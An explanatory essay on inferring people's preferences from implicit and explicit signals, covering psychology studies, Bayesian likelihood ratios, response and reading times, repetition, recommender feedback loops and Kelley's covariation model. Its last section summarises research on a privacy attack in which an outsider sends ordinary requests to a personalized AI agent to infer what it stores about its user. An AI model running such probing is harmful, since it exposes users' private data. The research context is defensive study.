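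Even infants seem to infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017) showed 24 infants an animation in which a character jumped a low barrier to reach one figure but refused to jump a medium barrier. To reach a different figure, the character jumped the medium barrier but refused to jump a high one. The character then stood between the two figures on level ground and approached one of them.

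Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In this experiment, they looked for an average of 28 seconds when the character approached the figure for which it had made only the small jump, and 22 seconds when it approached the other. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced the barriers with ramps for another 24 infants and with gaps for another 32.

The character had reached each figure equally often, so the infants couldn't have relied on counting visits. It jumped the medium barrier but refused the high one, which showed both a lower and an upper limit on how much it valued the figure. Most records of user behaviour contain only the lower limit. A shop, for example, knows what its customers paid but seldom what price would have stopped them from buying.

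The character, like the donut-shop customers, was invented and had no real preferences, so the experiments can't show whether the inference is accurate. They do suggest that people make this inference before they can talk.

### Ranking choices by strength

When someone gives up an attractive alternative, it can be hard to tell which part of the chosen option made up for the loss. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders the only boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. She may love eggplant, but if that box is also the only one with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

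In one study, 85 students received a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice someone had made. For about half of the students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for sweet X. They ranked highest a person who took a single piece of X and left a bag containing four other kinds. They ranked lowest the people who had only one bag to take, and next lowest those who found X in every bag. A person who took X along with three other sweets, leaving a bag with just one, also ranked low. That person might have wanted any of the other three, or just more sweets.

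Jern and colleagues compared the students' average ranking with the predictions of a model that combines the exponential choice rule with Bayes' rule. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. They illustrate the model with a small example in which each sweet is worth 1 or 2 units to the person, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. X is a favourite if neither A nor B is worth more, which has a probability of 0.62 before any choice. The table adds likelihood ratios calculated from their figures.

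| Choice | Chance if X is a favourite | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that X is a favourite afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and A, over X and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| X and A, over B | 0.82 | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| X, over A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| X, over A and over B | 0.42 | 0.20 | 2.1 | 0.77 |

The chance of a choice if X is a favourite is, on its own, a poor measure of how strongly the choice indicates a preference for X. By that measure, the best evidence is taking a bag of X and A over a bag of B. People who like X usually take the first bag, but so do most other people, because it holds two sweets. When Jern and colleagues ranked all 47 choices this way, the correlation with the students' ranking was −0.51, so the order was closer to the reverse of theirs. Ranking the choices only by how surprising they were gave a correlation of 0.74. That method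 fails when there are four bags and all of them contain X, because taking any particular bag is fairly surprising but gives no evidence about whether the person likes X.

Another method, much like a points scale, scored each choice on ten features, such as the number of sweets taken and the number of bags left behind. With weights fitted to some of the choices, its average correlation on choices not used for fitting was 0.77, or 0.85 with a fitting method that guards against overfitting. The choice model averaged 0.98 on the same choices without any fitting.

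The other students ranked choices between electric shocks by how well the person seemed to tolerate shock X. They agreed less with one another, and the choice model's correlation with their ranking was 0.90. On unseen choices, the better points method came close to the model, with a correlation of 0.88, so the model's advantage was clear only for sweets.

### Time taken to choose

People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites experiments that found this pattern in choices between colours and between gambles, and a similar pattern when people had to say which of two numbers was larger. Response time can therefore be evidence of how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not show.

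The option a user chooses most often may not be the one they value most on average. Suppose a listener chooses between jazz and classical music on 100 evenings and picks jazz on 60 of them. On those evenings jazz is worth 1 unit more to them, but on the other 40 classical music is worth 3 units more. Averaged over all 100 evenings, classical music is worth 0.6 units more to them.

Response times could reveal this. If strong momentary preferences lead to quick decisions, the listener will choose classical music quickly and jazz slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove a general result about choices made within a time limit, such as two seconds. If the listener chooses jazz at least as often as classical music within every possible limit, the listener values jazz at least as much on average. The result holds for any pattern of random variation in the listener's tastes, provided that larger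 differences in value always produce faster choices. In the example, more of the quick choices would be for classical music, so the condition would fail and the result would not show which genre the listener prefers.

Response times can also help rank options that a user has never compared. If a user is slow to pick tea over coffee but quick to pick tea over juice, coffee is probably closer to tea in value, so the user probably prefers coffee to juice.

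Methods that infer the strength of a preference from response time need either repeated choices between the same two options or choices by many people. They also need a measure of the time spent deciding, excluding everything else. In ordinary use, a response may be slow because a phone call interrupted the user. People also differ in their usual speed, so one person's slow choice may be faster than another's quick one.

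*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one person. It uses the order of the times to train a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score an AI system's outputs. In each group, the model learns to assign larger differences in value to the faster choices. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a standard method that uses choices alone. The response times were also simulated, so this gain depends on how closely they resemble those of real people. In tests on image preferences, *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also found that adding response times improved on learning from choices alone.

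### Time spent reading

People usually assume that the longer someone stays on a page, the more it interests them. Early studies of newsgroups and free browsing supported this assumption. *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (Kelly and Belkin, 2004) reported much weaker support for it among people doing their ordinary work.

Seven doctoral students received laptops with logging software for fourteen weeks. Each week they sorted pages they had visited by task, using their own labels, such as writing a dissertation, shopping or reading the news. They also rated how useful each page had been for its task on a seven-point scale. The analysis covered about 2,800 pages.

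In a study of seven students, the time spent on a page was related to its usefulness for only one of them. For five students, the time differed according to the task. One kept news pages open significantly longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs. Some students also spent more time than others on pages of every kind.

Kelly and Belkin studied only seven students and did not claim that they represented users in general. Some tasks involved only a page or two, so the study could have missed a weak link between reading time and usefulness. The logging software also failed repeatedly, so the laptops provided reading times for only 58% of the pages. A server recorded times too, but for pages with both records, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.013). A preference learner may therefore have a poor measure of reading time even before it tries to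 infer preferences from it.

Differences in task could explain much of the disagreement with the newsgroup study, in which everyone had the same task. Suppose the signal is keeping a page open for at least a minute. When reading news, a user does this with 50% of the pages they find useful and 10% of the rest, a ratio of 5. When working on a dissertation, they do it with 90% of useful pages and 75% of the rest, because it takes a minute to find out that an academic paper isn't useful. The ratio is only 1.2.

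One remedy is to use a different threshold for each task. In *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information*, White and Kelly (2006) tested four methods of estimating relevance from display time, with thresholds tailored to the user or the task. Tailoring them to the task improved performance, according to a summary in *Personalizing Information Retrieval Using Task Features*. But this requires knowing the user's task, which is often uncertain too.

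### Whether explicit feedback is stronger

Explicit feedback, such as "Keep answers short from now on", often has a higher likelihood ratio than implicit feedback because the user is trying to express an opinion, which makes other explanations less likely. But explicit feedback isn't always stronger, because people's stated opinions vary too.

In 2009, Amatriain and colleagues had people rate the same films on different occasions and found that their ratings changed. Jasberg and Sizov ran a similar experiment with film trailers in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017). When users rated the trailers several times, only 35% gave consistent ratings, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more. Jasberg and Sizov suggest that each rating is a draw from a range of ratings the same person might give, depending on mood, situation and page design.

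This variation even affects tests of recommenders. Jasberg and Sizov scored three simple methods of predicting ratings against each round of the users' answers. One method, which always predicted a user's first rating, could rank best or worst of the three depending on the round, although the users and trailers were the same.

A rating can be weaker evidence of a preference than an action. Suppose 80% of people who love a film give it four stars or more, but so do 25% of everyone else, perhaps because they feel generous or admire the acting. People who love the film are then 3.2 times as likely as others to rate it highly. If 10% of people who love the film pay to see it again within a month, and only 0.5% of everyone else do, they are 20 times as likely as others to pay for a second viewing. The second viewing is implicit feedback, but it is stronger evidence than the rating because the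 ticket price deters people who don't love the film.

Explicit feedback can also measure something other than the preference the learner is trying to infer. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with what they expected. If users rate assistants in the same way, they may give a fairly good answer a thumbs-down because they expected an excellent one, and a thumbs-up may mean only that they expected worse. Neither rating would reliably show which of two answers a user prefers.

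### Expensive gifts

A user who does something expensive must have had a strong motive, but that motive may not be a preference for the thing itself. Suppose again that one in ten users likes beekeeping, and that a user buys an expensive hive. In a given year, 5% of users who like beekeeping buy one, as do 0.5% of other users, nearly all of them for someone else. The ratio is 10, so the purchase raises the probability that this user likes beekeeping from 0.10 to 0.53.

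A learner that didn't account for presents might assume that only 0.05% of other users would ever buy a hive, which would give a ratio of 100 and a probability of 0.92. Wang and colleagues go further and treat every purchase as certain evidence. They argue that even a buyer who is disappointed with a product has shown a preference for products of that type. This is reasonable for people shopping for themselves, but a daughter who buys her father a hive has shown only that she thinks he would like it.

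A higher price may not make a purchase better evidence of an interest in bees. It would put off people with a passing interest, but the daughter may be willing to pay it for her father's retirement. Her spending is good evidence that she cares about something, which in this case is her father rather than bees.

Details of an order, such as gift wrapping, are more useful than its price. If 0.4% of people who like beekeeping buy a gift-wrapped hive in a given year, and 0.4% of everyone else do too, the purchase has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that the user likes beekeeping therefore stays at 0.10, however much they paid.

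## What repetition adds and when it adds nothing

A gift-wrapped hive has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence that the buyer likes beekeeping, so ten such orders are no better than one. Weak signals with a ratio above 1 can add up, because the ratios of independent signals multiply. In the short-answer example, one request for a shorter answer has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the user generally prefers short answers from 0.30 to 0.46. A second request in an unrelated session doubles the odds again, to give 0.63, and a third brings the probability to 0.77:

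odds after three requests = 3/7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24/7

Six requests in six unrelated sessions have a combined ratio of 64. That is more than the ratio of 50 for typing "keep answers short from now on", so enough weak signals can together provide as much evidence as a strong one.

This calculation requires the sessions to be independent once we know whether the user has the preference. Among users who prefer short answers, those who asked for one on Monday must be no more likely than the others to ask on Thursday, and the same must be true among users who don't. The calculation must also include every session, not only those with a request. The table shows what happens to the same three requests when one of these conditions fails.

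| What happened | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the preference |
|---|---|---|
| One request in one session | 2 | 0.46 |
| Three requests in three unrelated sessions | 8 | 0.77 |
| Three requests in one afternoon | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Three requests in one afternoon, when the user is rushing | 1.4 | 0.38 |
| Three requests in ten unrelated sessions | 1.07 | 0.31 |

A log that lists only the requests would look almost the same in the last four cases.

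### Requests with a shared cause

The figures for a single afternoon follow from the earlier ones for hurry. Users are rushing a fifth of the time. When they are, 90% of those who prefer short answers ask for one, as do 80% of the rest. When they aren't, the shares are 27.5% and 5%. Suppose a user receives three answers in an afternoon, is either rushing for all of them or for none, and asks for a shorter version each time. The probability of this is:

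with the preference: 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.275³ = 0.162

without it: 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³ = 0.103

The ratio is about 1.6, so three requests in one afternoon are weaker evidence of a preference than a single request. The chance that the user is rushing is 64% after one request and 96% after three in a row, so hurry largely explains the repeated requests.

If the assistant can see from the calendar that the user is rushing, each request has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, so three requests raise the probability to 0.38. It would take six such requests to provide as much evidence as one ordinary request.

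Television viewing has the same problem. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender built from the records of about 300,000 set-top boxes. Many boxes stayed on one channel for hours. The viewer had probably wanted the show that was on when they chose the channel, but might have been asleep by the fourth show. Five shows in a row could therefore come from one decision, so Hu and colleagues gave each later show less weight. The third show after a change of channel counted for half its usual weight, and the fifth for about 2%.

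A learner that can't see the cause of a burst of actions could count the whole burst as one occasion. In the rushed afternoon example, even that would slightly overstate the evidence.

### Sessions without the request

In a given session, 60% of users who prefer short answers don't ask for one, compared with 80% of other users. A session without a request therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. If a user makes requests in three of ten sessions, the other seven almost cancel them. The combined ratio is 2³ × 0.75⁷, or about 1.07, which leaves the probability at 0.31.

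How often the user asks matters, not the total number of requests. Under these assumptions, the evidence favours the preference only if the user asks in more than about 29% of sessions. Someone who asks thirty times in a hundred sessions has a 0.45 probability of holding the preference, slightly lower than someone who asks once in their only session. Forty requests in a hundred sessions would make the preference nearly certain, and twenty would nearly rule it out. These results are so close to certain partly because the example assumes that every user asks in exactly 40% or exactly 20% of sessions, while real rates vary more.

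A quiet session counts against the preference only if the user had reason to ask for a shorter answer. Suppose that in five of the seven quiet sessions the user asked for a date or a conversion and got a one-line answer. Nobody would have asked for a shorter one, so those sessions have a ratio of 1. With only the other two counting against the preference, the combined ratio is 8 × 0.75² = 4.5 and the probability is 0.66. A learner therefore needs to record when users had reason to ask, as well as when they asked.

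### Averages in psychology

Unlike a count of requests, an average includes the occasions when nothing happened. Psychologists argued for years about how much can be learned from averages. In 1968 Walter Mischel questioned whether people's behaviour was consistent enough to support the idea of stable personality traits. Seymour Epstein replied that researchers had usually observed each behaviour only once or a few times, which made their measurements unreliable.

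Epstein published four studies in 1979 to show that averages over many days are more consistent than single-day measurements, as Krahe describes in *Personality and Social Psychology*. In one, people reported their emotions for a month. For six pleasant emotions, such as feeling happy or calm, the average correlation between first-day and second-day reports was 0.36. When Epstein averaged each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered days separately, the correlation between the two averages was 0.88. The same pattern appeared when acquaintances recorded someone's sociable and impulsive behaviour for two weeks, and in measurements ranging from heart rate to borrowing a pencil from the tutor.

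Charles Spearman and William Brown had independently published a formula for this effect in 1910. Reliability here means the correlation between two measurements of the same kind. If a single observation has reliability r, the average of n observations has reliability:

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2, the formula gives a reliability of 0.43 for the average of three observations and 0.71 for the average of ten. A reliability of 0.2 means that a fifth of the variation between observations comes from lasting differences between people and the rest from passing influences such as mood. Averaging ten observations leaves the lasting part unchanged and cuts the passing part to a tenth. The ratio of lasting to passing variation therefore changes from 1:4 to 1:0.4, which makes the lasting part 1 / 1.4, or 0.71, of the total. For Epstein's pleasant emotions, the formula predicts a reliability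 of 0.89 for fifteen-day averages, close to the 0.88 that Epstein found.

The formula assumes that the passing influences are unrelated from one observation to the next. Suppose that half of the passing variation comes from influences that last all week, such as exams or an illness. If a researcher makes all ten observations in one week, only the other half averages out. The average would then correlate at only 0.31 with the average from another week, however reliable it seemed within the week. More observations in the same week could not raise this correlation above 0.33.

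Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, avoided this by spreading their observations out. For six weeks, 42 students wore watches that sounded an alarm at two random times a day, and reported how they felt at that moment. The 3,512 reports showed that single responses were seldom very consistent, but average levels usually were. The stability of the averages over three weeks was 0.79 for positive feelings and 0.81 for negative ones. Diener and Larsen attribute this to moods, situations and other influences on single responses averaging out over many occasions.

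The number of observations needed depends on both the behaviour and the person. In Epstein's month of reports, the correlation between the first two days was 0.81 for people's tendency to discharge tension and −0.04 for self-punishment. When reports were averaged across days, nearly all of the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.90. The reliability of pleasant emotions, calculated separately for each participant, ranged from 0.13 to 0.95. Some users of an assistant may similarly have no steady preference about length, so an average of their requests would not describe any of their sessions well.

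Averaging also has critics. Monson and colleagues argued in 1982 that a set of behaviours may be easier to predict than a single one only because it is more likely to include a behaviour that is predictable by itself. In their data, once a set contained one such behaviour, adding others didn't improve the correlation with a personality measure. Ten seemingly weak signals may likewise be useful mainly because one of them is strong. Mischel and Peake accepted that averaging makes behaviour look more stable over time, but denied that it does as much for consistency across situations.

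### Counts as confidence

Recommenders usually work with counts of user actions. Hu and colleagues argued that a high count is evidence that a preference exists, but not that it is strong. A viewer may see their favourite film once and watch a series they quite like every week. But someone who watches a show repeatedly is more likely to enjoy it than someone who watched it once.

Their method turns the number of viewings, r, into two quantities. (A viewer who watches 70% of a show once has r = 0.7.) The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence c rises with r in one of two ways:

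linear: c = 1 + α × r

logarithmic: c = 1 + α × log(1 + r / ε)

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and a value of 40 worked well. The constant ε sets the scale of the logarithm.

The system describes each viewer and each show by a list of numbers. To predict a viewer's preference for a show, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It learns the lists by making the following loss as small as possible:

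loss = sum over all viewers and shows of c × (p − prediction)² + a penalty for large numbers in the lists

The count changes the penalty for an error, but the target is 1 whether the viewer watched a show once or five times. If the system predicts 0.5, then with linear weights and α = 40 the penalty is 10.25 for one viewing and 50.25 for five. Training therefore pushes the prediction towards 1 more strongly for the show watched five times.

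For a show the viewer never watched, the target is 0 and the confidence is 1, so the same prediction adds a penalty of only 0.25. Hu and colleagues kept these shows in the calculation because otherwise nearly all the data would be positive. They gave the shows little weight because the viewer might not have known about them or been free to watch them. Every unwatched show gets the same low weight, which keeps the calculation fast. Hu and colleagues noted that a more careful method would treat a show that clashed with a favourite programme differently from one the viewer ignored.

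The system was trained on four weeks of viewing and tested on the following week, leaving out shows the viewer had already watched. Each show watched in the test week was scored by its position in that viewer's list of recommendations, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Random lists would average 50%.

| Method | Average position of watched shows |
|---|---|
| Most popular shows first | 16.46% |
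| Predict the number of viewings | 13.40% |
| Predict whether the viewer watched, all pairs weighted equally | 10.49% |
| Predict whether the viewer watched, weighted by confidence | 8.56% |

(The last three methods use lists of 100 numbers.) Using the count as a measure of confidence gave the best recommendations, while treating it as the strength of a preference gave worse ones than ignoring repetition altogether.

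However, most of the final improvement probably didn't come from repetition. Some counts ran into the hundreds because video recorders recorded the same programme for many hours a day, so Hu and colleagues used the logarithmic formula with ε = 10⁻⁸. With that setting, five viewings count for about 9% more than one, and a hundred for 25% more. Watching 1% of a show still gets three quarters of the weight of watching it all. The weights mainly make viewings count far more than non-viewings.

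Both formulas also leave out how many opportunities the viewer had to watch. A viewer who watched two of twenty episodes has the same count as one who watched both parts of a two-part drama, although the first viewer declined, or at least missed, the other eighteen episodes.

### Playing a song again

People often replay songs, so music is a good test of whether repetition shows preference. Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, questioned whether each new play should add to a learner's confidence. Psychologists have found that people often come to like something more as it becomes familiar, and then tire of it. A low play count may therefore mean that a listener dislikes a song or doesn't know it well yet, and a high count may belong to a song they no longer want to hear.

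The data came from the streaming service Deezer and covered about 11 million interactions between 40,600 users and 12,500 songs. The researchers kept only songs that a user had not played in the first six months of the records, to follow each song from the user's first encounter with it. They counted at least 30 seconds of play as a listen and anything less as a skip. They dropped the 1% of user-song pairs with more than 57 repetitions.

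For each number of previous plays, they estimated the probability that a user would listen to the song rather than skip it. They used a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability with two parameters that work like counts of listens and skips. Both parameters started at 5, a weak assumption that listening and skipping are equally likely. Each listen added 1 to the first parameter, and each skip added 1 to the second. The estimate is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. If 80 of 100 users listened, for example, the estimate would be 85 / 110, or about 0.77.

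The distribution also narrows as data accumulate, so its width separates two kinds of uncertainty. An estimate near 0.5 with a narrow range means users divide between listening and skipping, while a wide range means there are too few observations to tell.

After the first play, the probability of listening again rose with each further play, peaked at around ten plays, and then fell. The range widened at high counts because fewer users got that far. Users were also especially likely to replay a song about 24 hours after the last play, or straight after it ended, when they were probably playing it in a loop. A Deezer summary with the same title contrasts a ninth play after a one-day gap, which fits a strong pattern, with a fortieth play after long gaps, which is much less predictable.

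Listening can be predictable without being good evidence of a preference. Deezer suggests that people often replay a song after a day because they are in the same situation as before, such as commuting or exercising. That situation may be a shared cause of both plays, like the rushed afternoon. The model also doesn't supply a likelihood ratio, because it estimates how likely an average user is to listen without comparing users who like the song with those who don't. Sguerra and colleagues note that someone who still plays a song constantly after dozens of plays falls in the uncertain part of this averaged model, although that person may be the song's greatest fan.

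To see whether the estimates were useful, they put them into Hu and colleagues' recommender in place of the usual counts, this time giving songs that a user had never played a confidence of 0. They compared three standard weights with three of their own:

- the number of listens, its logarithm, or a logarithm adjusted for the song's popularity
- the sum of the estimated listening probabilities for all of a user's interactions with a song, or the logarithm of that sum
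- a sum in which they first divided each probability by a measure of its uncertainty

They tested all six on Deezer and on data from the music site Last.fm. For each user, the system had to find two songs that the user later played for the first time. Recall is the share of these songs that appeared among the top 10 or 20 recommendations. NDCG is a score that gives more credit for songs nearer the top. All figures are percentages.

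| Data | Weight | Recall, top 10 | Recall, top 20 | NDCG, top 10 | NDCG, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Number of listens | 2.385 | 4.754 | 1.289 | 2.013 |
| | Logarithm | 2.360 | 4.693 | 1.252 | 1.966 |
| | Logarithm, adjusted for popularity | 2.366 | 4.720 | 1.260 | 1.980 |
| | Sum of probabilities | 2.424 | **4.835** | 1.330 | **2.069** |
| | Logarithm of that sum | 2.366 | 4.720 | 1.260 | 1.980 |
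| | Sum divided by uncertainty | **2.467** | 4.805 | **1.349** | 2.065 |
| Last.fm | Number of listens | 3.304 | 5.721 | 1.927 | 2.673 |
| | Logarithm | 3.434 | 5.723 | 1.990 | 2.695 |
| | Logarithm, adjusted for popularity | 3.252 | 5.615 | 1.916 | 2.644 |
| | Sum of probabilities | 3.435 | **5.801** | 2.008 | 2.736 |
| | Logarithm of that sum | **3.510** | **5.801** | **2.049** | **2.757** |
| | Sum divided by uncertainty | 3.330 | 5.722 | 1.944 | 2.682 |

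On Deezer, dividing by uncertainty worked best for the top 10, and the plain sum of probabilities worked best for the top 20. On Last.fm, the logarithm of the sum won or tied on every measure. Two of the Deezer rows are identical to the last digit, including their margins of error, which suggests that someone copied one by mistake.

The gains over plain counting are small. On Deezer, recall in the top 10 rose from 2.385% to 2.467%. If a thousand users had two thousand songs to find between them, the recommender would find about 49 instead of 48. On Last.fm, recall was about 6% higher in relative terms than when weighting by the number of listens, but only 2% higher than when weighting by its logarithm. The best results were statistically significant in repeated runs, so they are unlikely to come from the recommender's random starting values. We can't tell from this whether the same weight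 would work best on a third service, and the best weight already differed between these two.

The gains were small partly because the typical user in these data played a song only once, which leaves no repetition to interpret. The test also measured whether the new weights helped find other songs, not whether a tenth play shows that the user likes the song itself more.

### Repetition that the learner causes

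A preference learner can also produce the repetition that it then counts as evidence. Suppose a user clicks a beekeeping video by accident, so the site shows them twenty more over the next week. They click two. The site now has three clicks on beekeeping videos and more reason to recommend them.

The two new clicks look like confirmation only if the site ignores how many videos it showed. In an earlier example, half of the people who like beekeeping click a beekeeping video when they see one, as do a tenth of everyone else. Two clicks alone have a ratio of 5 × 5 = 25 and would raise the probability that this user likes beekeeping from 0.10 to 0.74. But an uninterested user would click two videos in twenty on average. Each of the eighteen videos the user passed over has a ratio of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. Including them brings the combined ratio to about 0.0006 and the probability to below 1 in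 10,000. The true figure would be less extreme, since a user who is busy that week may pass over many videos for the same reason, but the evidence still suggests that this user doesn't like beekeeping.

*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) traces the problem to a system that retrains on feedback for items it has already judged relevant. Users can respond only to what it recommends, so the data become less and less representative. If the operators also test the system on those data, the test has the same bias.

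*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with 100 artificial users whose preferences never changed. At each step, every user picked one item based on how much it appealed to them and how high the system ranked it. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the top-ranked one only if it appealed to them about six times as much.

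The researchers compared a recommender that trained once with one that retrained at every step on all the choices so far. They paired each user with the user the system considered most similar and measured how much their choices overlapped. The benchmark was the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences. With a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the benchmark and then returned to it. With constant retraining, the overlap kept growing beyond the benchmark for every method except random recommendation, with no corresponding benefit to users. The users who benefited least generally had choices most similar to those of the user they were paired with.

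The users' preferences were fixed, so the extra similarity could come only from the recommendations. On a real platform, nobody can observe users' true preferences, and an engineer might take the growing overlap as evidence of a shared taste. Chaney and colleagues warn that testing on past clicks may not reveal the error, because such tests favour recommenders similar to the one that shaped the clicks.

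*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that the feedback loop widened the range of products individual buyers purchased, while most of the recommenders concentrated total demand on a small set of items. A learner may then also misjudge its starting odds. If it uses sales to estimate how many people like a product, it will overestimate the appeal of the products it has been recommending.

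*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models a user who takes each item from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses for themselves from a wider set. A purchase log that doesn't record the recommendations mixes these two kinds of choice. Suppose a learner fills the whole list with beekeeping videos. Anything the user takes from it will be about beekeeping, so the subject of the video has a likelihood ratio of 1, as with the puppet's box of red discs. If the same user searches for a beekeeping video, that is much better evidence.

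Chaney and colleagues recommend that platforms at least record which recommender was running alongside what users did. They also tried weighting some observations more than others to correct for the influence of recommendations. In early tests with constant retraining, this made users' choices less similar to each other and more beneficial to the users. Another remedy is to vary what the system shows. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) points out that more diverse content can help a system learn when its predictions of what a user will engage with are very uncertain. For example, a page with one beekeeping video among nine on other subjects gives the user a chance to show that they prefer something else.

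Acting on a preference can also stop the user from showing further evidence of it. Suppose an assistant sees three requests for shorter answers in three unrelated sessions, estimates a 0.77 probability that the user prefers short answers, and starts writing them. The user is satisfied, so they don't ask again. If the assistant keeps applying the old likelihood ratio of 0.75 to each session without a request, ten such sessions will lower the probability to 0.16, and it will go back to writing long answers. The old ratio came from sessions with long answers, so it doesn't apply once the answers are short.

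## Consistency across contexts and over time

When an assistant switches to short answers, it puts its user in a new context, where silence no longer means what it did. Such changes make signals harder to count, but comparing contexts can also help a learner find out why someone acted. In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley, who also proposed the discounting principle, suggested that people attribute behaviour to whichever possible cause tends to be present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it doesn't. Psychologists call this the covariation model.

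### Kelley's three comparisons

Suppose a user asks an assistant to shorten a draft email. Kelley's model compares the request with other behaviour in three ways:

- Consistency compares it with what the same user does with draft emails on other occasions. It is high if they usually shorten them.
- Distinctiveness compares it with what the user does with other kinds of text. It is high if they shorten emails and little else.
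- Consensus compares it with what other users do with similar drafts. It is high if most of them shorten the drafts too.

| Consistency | Distinctiveness | Consensus | Likely cause of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The user prefers short text in general |
| High | High | Low | The user prefers short emails |
| High | High | High | The assistant's draft emails are too long |
| Low | High or low | High or low | Something about the occasion, such as hurry |

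A learner can calculate consistency, distinctiveness and consensus from a log that includes the tasks in which the user asked for no changes. Suppose a user asked for a shorter version in four of five email tasks and in none of five explanations. Consistency for emails is 0.80. One measure of distinctiveness is the difference between that rate and the rate for explanations, which is also 0.80. Consensus is the rate in other users' email tasks. If it is 0.20, this user probably prefers short emails. If it is 0.75, the drafts are probably too long for most people, and the developers should fix the drafts instead of storing a note about one user.

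High consensus also limits the likelihood ratio. Suppose 30% of users prefer short emails, and 75% of all email tasks include a request to shorten the draft. Even if users with the preference ask every time, the others must ask 64% of the time, so the ratio can't exceed about 1.6. Consensus becomes harder to measure once an assistant adapts to each user, because users no longer see similar drafts.

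Another psychologist, Bertram Malle, criticised the model in 1999 for not separating intentional behaviour from unintentional behaviour. The same criticism applies to logs. A user with a cracked screen may hit the wrong button every day and in every app, while few other people do. Applying the model would correctly place the cause on this user's side, but the presses are unintentional and so aren't evidence of a preference.

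### Which contexts are comparable

These comparisons depend on which occasions the learner groups together. Two occasions are comparable for inferring a preference if the same action would have about the same likelihood ratio in both. Differences in the task, the stakes, the audience or the available options can change that ratio.

Someone may be happy with two lines about a film but want every exclusion spelled out in an answer about travel insurance, where a mistake would cost them money. The audience can matter just as much. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who asks for help with a paper. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because of earlier disagreements, but on computational methods when it is Dr. Park, who has argued for them.

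Differences in the options a user is given are easy to miss because the assistant creates them. If it drafts 300-word emails and 80-word explanations, a user who always wants about 80 words might ask for shorter versions of four emails out of five and no explanations out of five. The user's preference is the same in both contexts, and only the assistant's default length differs. Comparing the user with others helps here, since they would probably find the email drafts too long as well.

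No two tasks match in every respect, so a learner that required a perfect match would have nothing to compare. Even splitting each of these four features into two levels gives sixteen groups, more than the ten tasks in the example.

### Why variety helps

Behaviour that persists when circumstances change is better evidence than behaviour that recurs in the same circumstances. Suppose 30% of users generally prefer short answers, another 30% prefer them only on a phone, and 40% have neither preference. Users ask for a shorter answer in 80% of the sessions in which they want one and in 10% of other sessions. The table shows the probability that a user has the general preference.

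| What the user did | Probability of the general preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 |
| Asked in four phone sessions | 0.50 |
| Asked in five phone sessions | 0.50 |
| Asked in four phone sessions and one at a desk | 0.89 |
| Asked in four phone sessions but not in one at a desk | 0.18 |

The phone requests soon rule out users with neither preference. Further phone requests don't help distinguish the two remaining explanations, because both predict them equally well. This holds even if the phone sessions are weeks apart and otherwise unrelated, since they all share the small screen. A single session at a desk is enough to distinguish the two.

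Seeing a behaviour in different contexts helps rule out only the alternative causes that differed between those contexts. If the user was also rushing at the desk, the fifth request is little evidence against hurry as the cause.

### A rule for evidence from different tasks

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use changes of task in a similar way in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, but they study AI agents rather than people. In the privacy attack they examine, an outsider, such as a service provider, sends ordinary requests to someone's personal agent and tries to work out what the agent has stored about its user. The outsider has much the same problem as a preference learner, since both see only choices and have to rule out other explanations for them.

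The method first sets aside anything the request already specified. If the outsider asks for a vegetarian restaurant, they learn nothing about the user from a vegetarian suggestion. But when the request leaves diet open and the agent recommends vegetarian places, the outsider can hypothesize that the agent has a vegetarian diet on record for the user. The method then sorts the agent's behaviour into four categories.

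| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct support | The agent explicitly links a choice to information about the user, or supplies the value in an action | It enters "vegetarian" on a booking form |
| Support from a later open request | A later request leaves the matter open, and the agent makes a compatible choice | It orders vegetarian catering |
| Contradiction | A comparable open request leads to a choice that the hypothesis rules out | It orders a menu full of meat |
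| Omission | The matter doesn't come up in the response | It proposes a date for the dinner |

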